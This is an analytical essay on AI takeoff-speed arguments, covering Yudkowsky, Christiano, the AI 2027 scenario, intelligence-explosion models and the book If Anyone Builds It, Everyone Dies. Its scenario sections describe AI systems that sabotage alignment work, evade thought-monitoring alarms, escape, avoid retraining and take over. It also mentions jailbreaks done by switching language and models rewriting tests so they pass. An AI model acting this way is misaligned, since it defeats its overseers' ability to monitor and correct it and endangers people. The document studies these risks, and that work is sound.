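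Others have tried to argue for sudden capability gains without relying on self-improvement. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that Einstein made key discoveries faster than all other theoretical physicists together because he was smarter than any of them in certain respects, and that an AI that reached his level might therefore advance very quickly without getting any smarter. The argument relies heavily on one person, and Einstein's theories still had to wait for other people's observations. It might fit theoretical physics much better than fields that depend on slow experiments.

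### Bensinger puts speed first

Yudkowsky's list is long and, by his own account, badly organized, so his colleague Rob Bensinger wrote a shorter one, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). The first of its ten points is that AI will vastly outperform people immediately, or very quickly, once it can do science, technology, engineering and mathematics as well as smart human specialists, across all the work they do in a field.

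Yudkowsky's reasons are mostly about how poorly human brains are suited to science. Evolution never selected people for doing it, and they can hold only a few things in mind at once and can barely multiply two smallish numbers in their heads. Engineers can design AI specifically for scientific work and run it on the large stock of computers that trained it. Any one of these advantages might be enough to take AI past human level. AI would stay near human level for long only if its abilities landed in a narrow range and remained there.

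The first half of this is a persuasive reason to think that AI will overtake us, but it is less informative about how quickly. A system can spend a long time in the human range without aiming for it, if it improves slowly. Suppose the best scientists are three times as capable as average ones on some agreed scale. An AI that improves by 10 per cent a year takes eleven and a half years to cross that range, while one that doubles every month crosses the same range in about seven weeks. Bensinger therefore still needs evidence about the rate, and his evidence is that AI has often quickly passed human ability on narrow tasks such as Go.

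AI has advanced more slowly in mathematics. It took a little over four years to go from solving two olympiad problems to a perfect score in July 2026. That progress covers only part of the human range, and we can't infer from it how long the rest will take. Four years is much longer than AlphaGo Zero's three days of training, but much shorter than the decades governments would need to adjust at their usual pace.

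One of Yudkowsky's forecasts from 2021 did badly. Ngo asked him to imagine AI bringing a century's worth of change within a decade, so that people were ten times richer before the dangerous systems arrived. Yudkowsky said he expected nothing remotely like that, and that AGI would kill everyone before anyone commercialized self-driving cars. Waymo now sells driverless taxi rides in several American cities. This is some evidence against his view that the world will see little effect from AI until the end, though a taxi service is a much smaller change than a tenfold increase in wealth.

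As Bensinger understands it, even Christiano's soft takeoff leaves little time between AI that matches human scientists and superintelligence. He describes Christiano as betting on a longer lead-up, with decades between GPT-4 and AI that can do science as well as people. If he is right, the two agree that the last part of the takeoff will be fast but disagree about how much of the world will have changed by then.

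### Removing the fast takeoff

The table shows what happens to the main items if AI takes ten years to go from human level to superintelligence.

| Items | Claim | If takeoff lasts ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Human ability is no ceiling for AI. | Stands, but people have longer to react. |
| 2 | A sufficiently capable AI could overpower humanity. | Stands, unless defences have kept up. |
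| 3 | People must align a dangerous AI on the first try. | Stands. |
| 4–7 | Rivals will soon follow, so somebody must stop them with one drastic act. | Rivals still follow, but many smaller measures may do instead. |
| 12–14 | Some problems appear only in highly capable AIs. | Stands for those problems, with more time to fix the others. |
| 15 | Fast gains break many safety properties together. | Fails. |
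| 16–22 | Training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals, and abilities generalize further. | Stands. |
| 34–35 | Superintelligences would cooperate with each other and exclude people. | Stands. |

The argument that AI poses a serious risk of killing everyone doesn't need a fast takeoff, because items 3 and 16 to 22 are enough to support it. Yudkowsky's conclusion is much stronger, and it is harder to support without a fast takeoff, since a takeoff lasting ten years would give people a long time to find something that works.

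How much those years help depends on how productive alignment research is. Suppose a slow takeoff gives researchers ten years before the first critical try, and they have a fixed chance each year of finding a reliable method. If that chance is 10 per cent, they succeed about 65 per cent of the time, and a prediction of near-certain extinction is clearly wrong. If it is 1 per cent, they succeed only about 10 per cent of the time, so a slow takeoff reduces the risk of extinction from almost certain to very likely. Yudkowsky's opinion of the field is bleak enough to fit the lower figure, since he says in item 38 that a billion dollars would mostly buy noise.

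The lower figure also fits Bensinger's remark that he would be outright optimistic if he learned that AGI was two hundred years away, since at 1 per cent a year the chance of success over two centuries is about 87 per cent. Both writers, then, seem to believe that enough time would help, but that ten years is not nearly enough. Fast takeoff is a secondary premise for Yudkowsky's strong conclusion, because it removes a chance of rescue that his other claims have already made small. Removing that chance matters much more to a reader who has more confidence in alignment research than he does.

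His strong conclusion also depends on a sudden change in AI *behaviour*, and his argument can't drop this assumption in the same way. If the behaviour of weaker systems were a reliable guide to that of stronger ones, the first critical try would be like opening a bridge slightly longer than the last one, which engineers routinely do successfully. Items 12 to 14 deny that it is a reliable guide. They don't require a short takeoff, but they do require dangerous behaviour to appear without much warning.

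### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He was known as the moderate in this dispute, but he agreed with Yudkowsky on several points. He thought that AI had a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity, that there might never be a clear alarm, and that AI's share of the world's intellectual work could grow from a tiny minority to a large majority within a few years.

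His first disagreement was about the critical try. He accepted that people have to get it right, but he thought Yudkowsky slid from this to a different claim, that nothing they learn beforehand will be of much use. Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal from experiments on weaker systems, as they do in other sciences. What worried him was that nothing forces developers to finish the job before they go on to the next system. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific one not so much harder. (Yudkowsky does say in item 3 that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, so he and Christiano differ over how well it will carry over.)

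Christiano also repeated his view that AI will get better at AI research gradually, without crossing a threshold. He argued that by the time any system could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems would have either transformed science or killed people in more mundane ways. If those earlier systems could do alignment research, people wouldn't have to solve the whole problem alone.

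Ngo had made nearly the same suggestion in 2021. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to solve alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, two of the most dangerous skills it could have. He would rather use an AI that thought only about nanotechnology. Ngo doubted that AIs trained mainly to answer questions would decide to take over the world at anything like human level. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI no cleverer than a village idiot could probably give useful answers safely if it had trained only on something like mathematics, but he was more worried about one at the level of Einstein. Christiano and Ngo would have time to use the help if AI took years to get from the first level to the second, but not if it took a month. Speed matters most to Yudkowsky's argument here, because it determines whether anyone can use AI to prepare for the first critical try.

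### Is evolution a good guide?

Item 15 and the sharp left turn both depend on the comparison with evolution, which Christiano thought was weak. Developers try to shape what their systems care about, whereas no one guided evolution to make people care about having descendants, so he suggested animal breeding as a better comparison. He thought people carefully bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite plausibly have both qualities at today's level of intelligence, and that the process might fail only at levels far beyond it.

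Ngo had a different objection. He told Yudkowsky that he used to find the argument from human evolution fairly compelling, but that it looked weaker once he had thought about the details. He attributed part of the human leap to a sharp cultural shift, which won't occur when developers train AIs. Critics had made a similar point about Bostrom's fast reader, arguing that an AI that has already read most of what people have written can't gain all that knowledge at once later. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that AIs have their own equivalents of culture. Copies of one system can share everything any of them learns, which passes on knowledge far better than talking does.

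Tallinn asked why, if general intelligence leads so quickly to more of it, people stayed at the edge for something like a hundred thousand years without going over. Yudkowsky suggested that people hadn't become intelligent enough for further progress to be easy before evolution stopped raising their intelligence, or that building AI is what going over the edge looks like. The second answer implies that the human takeoff has been very slow.

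Yudkowsky anticipated some of these objections in item 15. He wrote that evolution is the only process we have seen produce general intelligence, and that when it did, the result stopped pursuing the goal evolution had selected for. He urged readers to be suspicious of anyone who ignores that one warning. A single case is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it can't show that the same thing will happen under a different training process, and it is very weak evidence about whether the change would take a week or a decade.

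## The AI 2027 scenario (2025): the feedback loop as a dated forecast

By 2022 Yudkowsky's case for catastrophe made little use of AI that improves AI. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, put that idea back at the centre of the argument and gave it dates. It describes how a fictional American company called OpenBrain goes from unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence in December 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, wrote it with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it as a readable story. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who presented the project's later work in 2026, it had millions of readers, including the US vice president.

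The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI that matches people at nearly everything, but their median dates were somewhat later. They also thought the scenario's central year, in which AI goes from doing most of an engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks, could plausibly go about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from roughly ten weeks to five years.

### A company made of copies

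OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, hoping to outpace its American rivals and China. *AI 2027* tracks the effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which *AI 2027* takes to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, so a tenfold multiplier speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

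| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, which codes well under close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good as the top research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, with most human researchers no longer useful | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 |

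In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times their speed. Algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, because coding is one part of research and the company has a limited number of chips for experiments. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at about 50 times human speed accelerate progress only 50-fold. AI 2027 therefore doesn't assume that progress speeds up in proportion to the amount of thinking.

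These copies write code, run experiments and prepare training data, and the company uses the results to train the next model. Because no copy modifies itself, this is an intelligence explosion but not recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, although the June 2027 chapter is titled "Self-improving AI". The closest any system comes to improving itself is a training method in which Agent-3 works through a problem slowly, with a lot of compute, and OpenBrain then trains it to reach the same answer quickly. AlphaGo learned in a similar way.

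Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Its coding forecast uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of tasks AI can handle, based on the time a skilled person needs to do them. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months afterwards. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI could complete software tasks that would take a person years, succeeding four times out of five. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, which sets out the method, assumes that no government or company deliberately slows AI development.

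### 118 years of research in ten months

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain why they forecast such a fast path from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. They divide the path into three steps between four milestones. A superhuman coder matches the best human coder, and a superhuman AI researcher matches the best human AI researcher, but both work much faster and more cheaply than people. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than any human at AI research, and an artificial superintelligence is far better than the best human at every cognitive task.

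For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would take without AI help or extra computing power, then how much AI would speed them up. The last column below uses their median figures and assumes the speedup multiplier rises exponentially during each step. A step that needs *H* years of human research takes *H*(1/*a* − 1/*b*)/ln(*b*/*a*) calendar years if the multiplier rises from *a* to *b*.

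| Step | Human research needed | Multiplier | Calendar time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

Altogether, 118 years of research take a little over ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland ran simulations with the full ranges of their estimates and got a median of about a year. Most of the compression happens because the multiplier keeps rising. If it stopped at 25, the same research would take about five years.

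The AI 2027 forecasters got the multiplier of 5 by guessing at several benefits of fast, cheap coding, such as wasting less computing power on faulty experiments, and multiplying them. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they thought too high. Two other methods gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. For the next stage they surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The answers implied that a company whose researchers all had the best researchers' judgement about experiments would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose researchers all had median judgement. Two such jumps multiply the speed by about ten, which raises 25 to 250. Eight people's guesses about human researchers are very weak evidence about AIs far beyond the human range, and the forecast includes a disclaimer that it relies substantially on intuition.

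The 19 years are also a guess, but one that allows for diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that people would need ten years of research to build an AI equal to the company's median researcher and five more to match its best, which would increase cumulative research by half. They defined the superintelligent researcher as exceeding the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median, on a logarithmic scale. Cumulative research must therefore grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34. If matching the best researcher took ten more years instead of five, the 19 years would become 60, and the step would take eleven months instead of under four.

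AI 2027 gives an 80 per cent range of 2.4 to one million years for people to complete the final step. Assuming that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the corresponding range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. AI 2027 predicts a fast takeoff, but its forecast includes a fair chance that better software alone would not produce one in our lifetimes.

### When software improves itself faster and faster

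Bostrom's equation left open how quickly minds become harder to improve. Economists can estimate something similar from data. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) apply this method to AI that has taken over all AI research. They hold the number and type of chips fixed, so any explosion has to come from software. Let *r* be the number of times software capacity doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

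Doubling the software then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. But the researchers are now AIs running on that software, so each doubling also doubles the workforce, and the next one takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates, but if it is below 1, they get longer and the explosion dies out.

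The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took a month and *r* stayed constant.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings | Where the value comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years | Eth and Davidson's low figure with fixed hardware |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years | Eth and Davidson's example of a fizzle |
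| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months | The dividing line |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | Davidson's 2025 estimate |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | Davidson's 2022 estimate, and Eth and Davidson's high figure with fixed hardware |
| 4 | 0.59 | 2.5 months | Kokotajlo and Lifland |

Once *r* is well above 1, its exact value has little effect on the forecast. Raising *r* from 2 to 4 shifts the forecast by less than a month, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 shifts it by more than eighty years. Progress can start quickly even if it eventually fizzles out. Eth and Davidson estimate that with *r* at 0.7, AI capacity would still grow about thirtyfold in the first year, comparable to AI's overall rate of progress when they wrote.

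The best direct evidence on *r* comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It compared gains in the training efficiency of image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2022 with the number of researchers publishing in the field, and estimated *r* at 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. The range for image recognition is consistent with both an explosion and a fizzle, and the number of publishing researchers is a crude measure of research effort.

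Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4. They reasoned that improvements made after training add to those made during it, and that efficiency figures miss new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland develop the second point by suggesting that, although one can measure how little computing power a 2025 algorithm needs to match a 2015 system, a 2015 algorithm might not match a 2025 system with any amount. They remark that Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, could study for billions of years without playing as well as the top chess programs. This is a good reason to think efficiency figures understate progress, but it doesn't show by how much. Their value of 4 comes from the same guesses of ten and five years.

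### Chips, bottlenecks and harder ideas

The most serious objection to these estimates is that researchers made all the historical progress while computing power was growing rapidly. New chips let them run more and bigger experiments, and perhaps find easy improvements at scales nobody had tried before. With a fixed stock of chips, they might run out of improvements to find. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their range to between 0.5 and 2, which covers outcomes from an explosion in three months to slow progress over 85 years. They put the chance of a software explosion with a fixed stock of chips at 30 to 60 per cent.

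Progress might continue even with fixed hardware, for several reasons. More efficient software lets each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from systems that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Abundant AI labour could also check each experiment for mistakes before running it and stop it as soon as the result was clear. How much these methods would help is untested, because nobody has run a large research programme with vastly more researchers and no new chips.

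Researchers at Epoch AI were more sceptical. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, they think *r* is probably near or below 1 once the need for experiments and data is counted, and would soon fall further, so a software explosion would improve efficiency less than tenfold. The two sides also disagree about how much software can improve. Epoch AI's economic model, GATE, by default caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level, while Davidson's earlier model allows a trillion times. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats this room for improvement as one of three quantities that shape the result, along with *r* and the initial speed-up.

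Another version of the objection uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up part of a process. If 10 per cent of researchers' time goes on something AI can't speed up, research can go at most ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that AI could choose better experiments as well as run them faster. If researchers learn twice as much from each experiment, progress doubles even if the experiments take just as long. This is correct, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best possible mind could be at least a thousand times better at this than the top humans, mainly because people differ so much in this skill and show no sign of reaching a ceiling.

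David Thorstad's criticism of the singularity hypothesis is more general. He argues that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, that any slow part of the process can hold back the rest, and that predictions of sustained acceleration need strong evidence. The *r* condition already allows for ideas getting harder to find. At an *r* of 2, each doubling takes 41 per cent more work than the last, but progress still accelerates because the workforce doubles. The growing difficulty of finding ideas would rule out an explosion only if each doubling took more than twice the work of the one before. Computer chips are a well-known case of rising research costs, yet Eth and Davidson cite estimates of 5 to 7 for their *r*. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger, because the usual estimates of *r* come from a period when the supply of chips wasn't fixed.

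### How short can a cycle get?

Developers may also have to train each new generation of AI, which can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that AI could use some of its gains to make training faster. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months.

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that this can go on for long. The usual equations describe smooth change, and in them an *r* above 1 sends capability to infinity on a definite date. Ord's paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, instead treats improvement as a series of separate rounds, each of which takes some time. He proves that, however quickly the gains per round grow, capability then reaches infinity on a definite date only if the time per round shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.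 He thinks it highly unlikely that the time per round can approach zero, since training, testing and building chips all take some minimum time.

Ord's finding still allows very fast progress. If each round doubles capability and takes at least a month, growth is only exponential once rounds reach that minimum, but capability still increases about four-thousandfold a year. He expects progress to start at a human pace, accelerate as rounds get shorter, settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off. *AI 2027* needs only the early acceleration, because its multiplier rises from 5 to 2,000 rather than to infinity. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of AI progress every year and many of the same dangers.

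A fast takeoff might not need the software loop. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect about a century's worth of technological progress within a decade even without that loop, because AI research labour would grow much faster than the number of human researchers. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two other loops, one in which AI also designs better chips and one in which it also helps to build them. These would start more gradually, but could still happen if the software loop stalled.

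### The authors change their minds, twice

The authors began revising their forecast within weeks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the original calculations that December, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, mainly because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of that milestone and a 60 per cent chance within three. In April the median for a similar interval had been about a year, although that figure reflected Kokotajlo's judgement more than Lifland's.

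The forecasts soon moved part of the way back. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. These changes mostly concern when the takeoff starts, which is separate from how fast it goes. On speed, Lifland's figures make a takeoff of several years about as likely as a one-year takeoff, or more likely.

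### Two endings and a slower third

In the scenario's September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when random noise is added to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that look inside the model also show it thinking about deception and takeover far too often. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. A whistleblower leaks it in October, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using the model. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind. Because OpenBrain is making about a year of normal algorithmic progress every week, that lead amounts to more than eight years of normal progress.

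In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues developing its AI. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025), the AI directs a rapid build-up of robot factories, then kills everyone with a bioweapon once it has enough robots to manage without people. In the "slowdown" ending, the government concentrates computing power in one project and outside researchers join the alignment work. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to AIs whose reasoning people can read. The superintelligence it eventually builds obeys a small committee, which gains permanent control of the world.

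If the passage from superhuman coder to superintelligence took ten years instead of nine months, Agent-4 would probably still have the wrong goals, because *AI 2027* traces these to training that rewards whatever looks like success, at any speed. But the safety team's warning would matter far more. It is the warning shot that optimists about gradual progress hope for, and people fail to act on it in the race ending because they have weeks to decide and think they would lose the lead if they paused. With ten years they could gather better evidence, and a two-month lead would matter much less. The race ending as written therefore needs a fast takeoff, so that premise is *kept* under the removal test.

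The broader conclusion, that a misaligned AI could take control from people, depends less on fast takeoff, though fast takeoff still accounts for much of the risk. In a slower takeoff, companies could still ignore inconclusive evidence for years, as they do in Christiano's gradual catastrophes. The conclusion also depends partly on whether people can read the AIs' thinking. *AI 2027* says that if AIs still did most of their thinking in readable English when they automated research, their misalignment would be much easier to notice and the whole story would be more optimistic. The conclusion doesn't clearly require one company to be far ahead, either. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain.

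The authors' later advice supports that reading. In their 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of alignment work. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The authors evidently think that slowing down would remove much of the danger. But in their plan people spend the extra years on safety, and they don't suggest that a slow takeoff would be safe without that work.

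By late 2026 politicians and company leaders were treating AI that builds better AI as something to regulate in its own right. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This would set a minimum for Ord's time per round and allow at most four to six rounds a year. If each round doubled capability, it could still grow 16-fold to 64-fold in a year, so the benefit of the wait depends on how much developers can gain in each round. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had gone further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, but Congress has not passed it. *Reason* magazine reported in November that Casar also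 wanted the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That ban would have to define the term broadly to cover the *AI 2027* scenario, in which hundreds of thousands of copies build a successor and no single system needs to improve itself.

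## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (2025): expected by its authors, disputed as a premise

Five months after *AI 2027* appeared, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for readers new to these arguments. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die, and that the only sensible response is a worldwide halt to the research leading there. *AI 2027* had centred its story on AI that does AI research, but their book gives the idea only a few sentences. Critics and defenders soon disagreed about whether the argument can do without an intelligence explosion or whether Yudkowsky and Soares relied on one without defending it.

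### A forecast in passing

Yudkowsky and Soares state their view most clearly on page 27, where they write that the path to disaster may go through AI smart enough to help substantially with building smarter AI. There would then be "a possibility and indeed an expectation of a positive feedback cycle", in which one AI makes a smarter AI, which works out how to make one smarter still. So they expect an intelligence explosion, at least if AI reaches that point before people build a superintelligence directly.

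Yudkowsky and Soares discuss takeoff at more length on the book's website. They explain in *Resources for Introduction* that they wrote the book to cover the whole core argument and kept the website for background and details that weren't essential. The website's page on takeoff, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, begins with the answer "Probably."

The reasoning on that page is mostly about thresholds and only partly about self-improvement. Besides the reactor comparison Yudkowsky had used against Christiano, the main evidence is again a comparison with chimpanzees, whose brains have the same parts as ours but are a third or a quarter of the size. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that gradual growth could take AI across a similar threshold. They add that nobody knows how far away it is, because nobody knows what took our ancestors across theirs.

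A note on the same page adds that AI models grow by a factor of three or four quite quickly. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), GPT-3 had 175 billion, and one unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase in four years, or five or six expansions as large as the one from a chimpanzee's brain to ours. AI improved greatly over that period, but no single expansion produced a difference like the one between chimpanzees and people. Either size alone isn't what matters, or the threshold is at a larger size. The note allows for both and suggests that the missing piece might be something like long-term memory or the ability to go on learning. It also doubts that language or science will be the threshold for AI, because AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start.

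The feedback loop of AIs building smarter AIs is one of several proposed ways AI could take off. Someone could reject it and still think AI will probably take off, or accept it and find the other proposals fanciful. The page makes a good case that a threshold is possible, but gives less reason to think one is probable, since its best example is a single species.

MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction that the institute first posted in February 2025 and wrote independently of the book, begins with the AI companies' stated goal of building AI that can do anything a human can, and with recent progress that seems to have brought this goal within reach. It, too, does not start from an intelligence explosion.

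### Sable

Chapters 7 to 9 tell the story of Sable, an AI that a fictional company called Galvanic builds using three technical advances. One is that Sable reasons mostly in long lists of numbers instead of words. Another, "parallel scaling", lets it think much better when it runs on many more chips at once. Galvanic sets it to think for sixteen hours overnight. During the run, Sable sees that new skills would help it, that it can adjust its own parameters to get them, and that it can get around its training against escaping.

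Galvanic has alarms meant to detect forbidden thoughts, but they don't go off, because Sable has by then thought so much about how to think that its thoughts are in something like another language. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to an alarm that recognises talk of gods throwing lightning bolts, in English or in Spanish, but misses a speaker who has started to think about electricity and air pressure. They also give the real example of chatbots that companies trained, in English, in late 2022 to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024 users could still get round the refusals by asking in Portuguese.

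Sable escapes, works in secret, and takes over within months with the help of a biological virus. On page 135 it considers making itself much smarter but decides that it can't yet, because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem. A far more intelligent successor might not share Sable's goals, just as Sable doesn't share Galvanic's. So it takes over with roughly the abilities it already has, and the intelligence explosion comes only once it is in control. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, self-improvement came first and the takeover followed.

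The Sable story therefore needs very little of what people usually mean by a fast takeoff. It has no intelligence explosion before the takeover, and self-improvement is limited. One system does get far ahead, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed militarily. The only part of a fast takeoff that remains is an overnight jump in ability, and most of the later argument was about that.

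(The page 135 decision suggests a reason to doubt that explosions will happen at all. A commenter in the later debate argued that if greater intelligence makes AIs saner, they will notice that it is against their interests to build a superintelligence they can't align, and developers may find it hard to make them do it anyway. Another replied that the AI doing the work may have no coherent self to protect. It might simply be a tool for improving AI designs that doesn't know one of the designs is its own.)

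### Collier's charge and Harms's reply

Clara Collier reviewed the book in *More Was Possible* (2025) for Asterisk, the magazine she edits. She worries about superintelligence herself, but she thought the book failed to make its case. Fast takeoff, she wrote, is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that extinction is nearly inevitable, yet they spend two sentences on it in the introduction and never explain why they expect it. She also thought the evidence had turned against them. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, and it has now spent years there.

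Collier defines fast takeoff as progress that goes "rapidly and sharply" from below human level to above it on most intellectual tasks. This definition combines speed with discontinuity, and her argument depends on the discontinuity. She writes that people will have more than one chance to get alignment right as long as progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast. By her reasoning, a fast takeoff that followed existing trends would still undermine the book.

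Max Harms, who works at MIRI, answered her. Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, quotes an earlier wording of the review, in which she had called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". Harms tested this by going through another reviewer's summary of the book, point by point:

1. Machines can become smarter than people, and eventually will.
2. Companies grow AIs through training instead of designing them, so nobody understands how they think or can give them the right values.
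3. Training for general ability produces goals that nobody chose.
4. Nearly any goal gives an AI reason to want power and to remove threats, including us.
5. People get only one chance to set the goals correctly.

The remaining points are that extinction follows and that the world should stop. Harms found that the first four don't depend on takeoff speed, with one possible exception: a slow takeoff would leave time to learn how to align AI, so our present ignorance might not matter. He thought the second point would still hold as a description of AI now. That is true, but it concedes a lot, since the prediction is about later AI. He guessed that Collier was really objecting to the fifth point.

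Harms added that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the Sable story as they did to show that the core argument doesn't need self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had recommended the book, wrote in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book "very explicitly does not depend on the foom" and that Collier seemed to be arguing with a phantom.

Collier accepted part of this. Replying under Harms's post, she said she had used the most extreme of several formulations and that "foom" was inaccurate. She still holds that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. The published review now refers to fast takeoff and includes Yudkowsky's denial that he depends on it, along with her disagreement.

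Collier and Harms also disagreed about the history of the argument. Collier wrote that in 2006 Yudkowsky had expected an AI's values to change suddenly and drastically while it improved itself. If so, the intelligence explosion was once what made AIs dangerous, and without it Yudkowsky would have had no explanation for their bad goals. Harms remembered no such argument. In his memory, the worry had always been that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or how to build a process that would arrive at them. Whoever is right about 2006, in the 2025 book the bad goals come from ordinary training, whatever the speed of takeoff. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a critical post about the book, makes a milder version of Collier's complaint. It says that Yudkowsky and Soares once argued from a fairly sudden foom, and that in the book they tried to adopt a broader view but still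 sounded as if they held the old one.

### How sudden is Sable's jump?

Collier cited the story as evidence for a discontinuity. She wrote that an AI wakes up overnight with a completely new ability and desire to escape, and with a plan that succeeds.

One commenter replied that Sable just has more of the general ability it always had, which is to look at problems and try solutions until something works. Real models had already rewritten tests to pass them. Another commenter went through her description line by line and thought nearly all of it wrong. Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, had introduced reasoning in numbers. Sable's thoughts weren't new either, because the book itself says that AIs had considered ways to avoid retraining as early as 2024. Sable is the first AI to find a plan that works, but some AI has to be first even in a story where progress is smooth.

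The same commenter compared Sable with a real generation of models. Between GPT-4 and its successors, developers taught models to use tools such as a web browser and a programming environment, trained them to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, and began training them on large amounts of data from other AIs. Those are three large advances in about one generation, as many as Sable gets. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has said that the authors based the overnight run on the behaviour of OpenAI's model o3, which had recently done very well on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles that earlier systems had failed. He thinks AI progress regularly comes in steps of that size, which add up to fairly smooth curves.

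The comparison works for abilities but less well for safeguards. Another commenter accepted the corrections but still thought Collier had a point, because on page 123 Sable's new way of thinking improves its abilities and defeats the alarms at the same time. A more continuous story might not have combined the two. The commenter also suggested two possible replies. An update might scramble the AI's reasoning enough to defeat the alarms without making it more capable, or the company might loosen its guardrails for a safety test and see no reason to tighten them again because Sable behaved well.

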